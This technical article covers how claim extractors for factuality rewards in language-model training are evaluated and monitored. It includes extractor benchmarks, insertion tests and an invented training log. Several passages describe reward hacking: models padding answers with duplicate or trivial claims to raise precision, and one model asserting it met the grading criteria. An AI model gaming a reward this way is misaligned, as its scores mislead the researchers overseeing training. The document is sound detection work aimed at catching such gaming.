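The test data were 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote from web search results. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from them, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim. The table compares four extractors, all running on GPT-4o.

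| Extractor | Entailed claims | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful, but they omit 44% of the verifiable elements, partly because VeriScore defines a verifiable claim more narrowly. A reward that uses its extractor may therefore leave much of an answer unchecked. SAFE and DnD cover more of the verifiable elements but fail to filter out most opinions. Two other methods only classify whether a sentence contains a claim, and each was correct about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for Claimify.

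Claimify's coverage depends more on its selection stage than on disambiguation. Its overall coverage score (macro-F1 over elements) fell from 83.7 to 54.4 without selection and to 75.9 without disambiguation. When selection could discard sentences but not trim them, the score was 74.7. Someone who can't run the whole pipeline would lose the least coverage by dropping disambiguation or trimming.

Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the winning extractor and the measures used to evaluate it, and they used a single dataset. Language models did most of the judging, though the researchers' manual checks largely confirmed the results. The researchers disagreed with the entailment judge on 5 of 80 claims and accepted 97% of the coverage labels they reviewed.

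*Drift Inspector* (2026), a tool that extracts contribution claims from research abstracts, tested a model judge by mixing 44 deliberately invalid claims into a sample of 136 extracted ones. The judge, which had not seen the human labels, flagged 43 of the 44. Anyone testing a new extractor could check their judge similarly by planting claims with an altered date or a dropped condition.

The framework does not measure claim size or duplication. Metropolitansky and Larson exclude claim size because splitting has no clear endpoint. A claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be split until one piece is just the claim that California exists. They also deleted duplicate claims from the same sentence before scoring, so an extractor isn't penalised for producing them. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) proposes an evaluation that penalises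 both missing and redundant claims, which makes it better suited to a reward.

Coverage also needs to be measured separately for true and false statements, which these studies don't do. If an extractor misses false statements more often than true ones, its omissions raise the score. Planting known errors in a few hundred answers and comparing coverage of the two groups would reveal this.

### Why the verdict decides how much context is enough

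People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context, and they can misjudge it. Suppose John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles but opposes regulation elsewhere. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find the opposite view, and the verifier will reject a claim that the answer never made. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount has enough context even though it looks incomplete, because the phrase can only refer to the US Supreme Court.

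Metropolitansky and Larson therefore count missing context as a fault only if adding it would change the result. For each claim c, a model writes a second version, c_max, with as much context as possible. A verifier checks each version against evidence from its own search. If c passes, the verifier also checks c_max against the evidence found for c. The last column gives Claimify's results with Google Search.

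| Claim c | Version c_max | Evidence for c also supports c_max | Judged desirable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already complete | Identical | – | Yes | 16.3% |
| Supported | Supported | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| Supported | Supported | No | No | 7.9% |
| Supported | Not supported | Yes | Yes | 5.8% |
| Supported | Not supported | No | No | 6.5% |
| Not supported | Supported | – | No | 5.0% |
| Not supported | Not supported | – | Yes | 10.8% |

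Claimify reached 80.6% desirable results, and the other three extractors reached about 78%. A reward uses only the verdict, so the fifth and sixth rows matter most. Those two rows together account for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's, 12.5% of SAFE's and 13.0% of DnD's. On this evidence, the choice among these extractors hardly affects how often missing context changes the verdict.

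The method shows that a verdict changed, but not which verdict was right. For example, the answer with the wrong year yields the claim that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A version with full context would probably include "in 1910" and fail, so the short claim would count as lacking context. But the short claim is true, and an extractor that lists the year as a separate claim has already caught the error. Before using this measure to choose an extractor, it's worth reading the cases where a claim passes and its longer version fails.

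### Comparing the order of answers

An extractor can do well on all these measures and still change which answers training favours. A team can test for this by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, as training would, and scoring them with the planned extractor and a second one. The verifier, search method and formula should stay the same. When *MedScore* compared extractors, it likewise applied the same verification methods to every list of claims.

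Suppose the two extractors give these scores to four answers to one prompt.

| Answer | First extractor | Advantage | Second extractor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.15 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.80 | +0.05 |

Both extractors give an average score of 0.75, but they order three of the six answer pairs differently. Training with GRPO would push answers A and D in opposite directions depending on the extractor.

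Published comparisons often emphasise averages, which can hide such reversals. *VeriFastScore* reports a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore across the average scores of 12 models. It also reports that, in a comparison of extracted claims, the faster system sometimes joined unrelated clauses into a causal claim. Such errors can cancel out in a model's average but still decide a comparison between two answers, as a change in claim size did for the two Curie answers.

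Some disagreement between extractors is due to chance, because an extractor often returns a different list on a second run. The planned extractor should therefore score the same answers twice. If its two runs rank the answers in opposite orders for 8% of pairs, and it disagrees with the second extractor on 10%, the choice of extractor matters little, but it would matter a lot if they disagreed on 25%. One pair from each of 200 prompts is enough to estimate a disagreement rate near 20% with a standard error of about three percentage points.

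The rate can't show which extractor is better, so people need to read the reversed pairs. A consistent preference, for example for short sentences or repeated names, would be the most worrying finding because a model can learn to write that way. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a similar check in a different setting. It used an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the texts, since language models tend to favour text from their own family. It also confirmed that the six extraction errors were spread across the writing models. No published study of a claim-based reward appears to report a test of answer order.

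### Insertion tests

An insertion test makes a planned edit to an answer and records how the reward changes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran such tests on six metrics that check summaries against source documents. They first compared summaries that contained an error with minimally corrected versions, to measure how much a real improvement changed the scores. Then they left the error in place and either paraphrased the summary or appended true sentences from the source.

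For four of the metrics, the appended sentences often raised the score at least as much as the correction did. Even the fragment "the document discusses" raised scores. The four included AlignScore and MiniCheck, which were also used as verifiers in the studies of claim size and context above. A direct prompt to GPT-4o-mini was far less affected. These metrics don't use a claim extractor of the kind discussed here, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a claim-based reward. The comparison with a real correction can still be used to test such a reward, and the padding test by Jiang and colleagues applied similar reasoning to claim-based scores.

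The table applies the test to the Curie answer. The reward is plain precision, and the extractor keeps verifiable claims without removing duplicates or filler.

| Edit | Precision | Change | Desired change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the Chemistry date to 1911 | 4/4 | +0.25 | The largest gain |
| Add a paraphrase of "Curie was a physicist" | 4/5 | +0.05 | None |
| Add "Curie was a person" | 4/5 | +0.05 | None |
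| Add "Warsaw is in Poland" | 4/5 | +0.05 | None, or a loss |
| Add ten such claims | 13/14 | +0.18 | None, or a loss |
| Delete the year of the Chemistry prize | 4/4 | +0.25 | Less than the correction |

The answers in the test should vary in precision, because padding gains more where an answer has more errors. Adding n supported claims to an answer with S supported claims out of T raises precision by

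n(T − S) / (T(T + n)),

while correcting one error raises it by 1/T. The two gains are equal when

n = T / (T − S − 1).

Padding an answer with supported claims raises its share of supported claims more when the answer is less accurate, and a test limited to accurate answers would miss this. When 15 of 20 claims are supported, it takes five padding claims to raise the share as much as correcting one unsupported claim, but when only 7 of 20 are supported, two padding claims raise it more than one correction does.

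Researchers should decide what counts as failure before they see the results. *EditPropBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can carry a changed fact through a scientific manuscript, is a good example. Before interpreting any model's score, its researchers run simple programs that return the manuscript unchanged, return an empty document, insert hedges or cut the text short. Each program must stay within a preregistered bound. For a factuality reward, a reasonable rule might be that no insertion may earn more than a tenth of the gain from a correction, though the exact fraction is a matter of judgement. The test should cover the complete reward, including any relevance or length terms, because a term added to stop one kind of padding may reward another.

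### What to log during training

The reward alone is a poor guide to what a model is learning. In the first run by Amatya and colleagues, the reward averaged 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718 over successive 80-step blocks, while single batches fluctuated by up to 0.9. Changes in writing style would be just as hard to see in such data. It's better to have the model answer the same prompts every few hundred steps and measure those answers.

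The set should include prompts unlike the training data. During those 400 steps, the model never produced a malformed answer. Afterwards, it used the required format in 83% of its biographies but in only 6% of its answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

Five measures follow from the weaknesses in extraction: claims per 100 words, the share of sentences that yield no claim, the share of duplicate claims, the share of filler claims, and answer length. Their starting values depend on the extractor. Based on Metropolitansky and Larson's sentence-level results, VeriScore would find no claim in about 57% of the sentences in Copilot's answers, Claimify in 37%, and SAFE in 3%. Only changes measured with the same extractor are informative, and with SAFE the share of sentences that yield no claim would reveal almost nothing.

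Researchers have most often tracked answer length, which can rise or fall. In early runs described in *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward for facts alone made answers much shorter within a few steps. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward came from a checklist of criteria, average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The paper notes that longer answers contain more claims and so more chances of error, but it doesn't establish that the checklist caused the growth.

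Duplicates have also been a problem in earlier work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, rewarding it both for similarity to human critiques and for reaching the right judgement. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques. Comparing the two reward curves exposed the problem, because the similarity reward rose while the judgement reward fell.

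A sample of answers should also go through an extractor that the reward doesn't use. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed the extractor and verifier models for their final evaluation, but an extractor with different rules would be more informative. *OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how to regrade answers from the training run. Its model had learned to assert that its answers met the grading criteria, so the researchers searched for such phrases and had a second judge regrade the flagged answers. This judge was not allowed to give credit for the assertions alone and had to quote text for each criterion it accepted.

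### Reading an invented log

The following log shows a model being trained with plain precision as the reward. Each figure is a per-answer average over a fixed set of biography prompts. For simplicity, all duplicates are supported claims and none are filler.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the reward | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 20/24 = 0.83 |
| Words | 200 | 200 | 240 |
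| Claims per 100 words | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Sentences without a claim | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| Duplicate claims | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Filler claims | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Other supported claims | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Unsupported claims | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Precision with the second extractor | 10/19 = 0.53 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

The second extractor drops duplicates and filler, and it counts each sentence without a verifiable claim as one unsupported claim.

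Between steps 0 and 200, the model dropped six claims, four of them unsupported, and wrote two more sentences with nothing to check. Between steps 200 and 400, it added four duplicates and six filler claims. Useful supported claims stayed at eight and unsupported claims at four, so the second rise in precision came entirely from padding. Claims per 100 words returned to their starting value, so a researcher who compared only the first and last steps on that measure would have seen no change.

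The first rise has two possible explanations. If the new sentences praise the subject, the model has learned to fill space with text that the extractor skips. If they express uncertainty about a date, the model has learned to abstain when unsure, and the second extractor shouldn't penalise them. Leaving those sentences out of the count gives 10/18 (0.56) at step 0 and 8/12 (0.67) at both later steps. The first rise would then be a real gain in accuracy, though the model would also make two fewer correct claims. The second rise disappears whether the second extractor counts those sentences or leaves them out.

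Telling praise from abstention requires reading the sentences, but the claim counts show how selective the model was. For example, the Binary RAR model of Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped mostly false claims from its biographies. On short questions from the PopQA benchmark, the same training led the 8B model to abstain 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%, which would not have happened if it had abstained at random.

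The other measures can also change for harmless reasons.

| Pattern | What the model may be exploiting | Harmless explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims per 100 words | Vague wording that yields no claims | More explanation or honest uncertainty | Read what replaced the missing claims |
| More duplicates | Credit for repeated facts | A closing summary, or repeats from the extractor | Look for the repeats in the answer itself |
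| More filler | Credit for easy facts | Useful background, or mistakes by the relevance filter | Have people label a sample of the flagged claims |
| Shorter answers | Omission of every uncertain claim | Fewer errors and less wordiness | Count the useful correct claims |
| Longer answers | Padding | More correct detail | Score the answers with the second extractor |

A researcher who sees one of these patterns may want to add the measure to the reward, but the model can then exploit that measure too. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this after its model learned to give brief, uninformative answers. The added term was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers became longer, but the conflict between accuracy and detail remained. In the invented log, that term would fall to 0.70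 at step 200, when the model may have been abstaining honestly, and return to 1 at step 400 because of the padding. At least the second extractor and the filler labels should therefore stay out of the reward.

The log should also come with a rule for stopping training. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint's score fell by more than 10% on any of their general-ability benchmarks. Their VeriScore model still fell by more than that on AlpacaEval, so the rule either did not cover that model or did not catch the decline in time. A limit on duplicates and filler could give an earlier warning because padding directly increases both, but this is untested.
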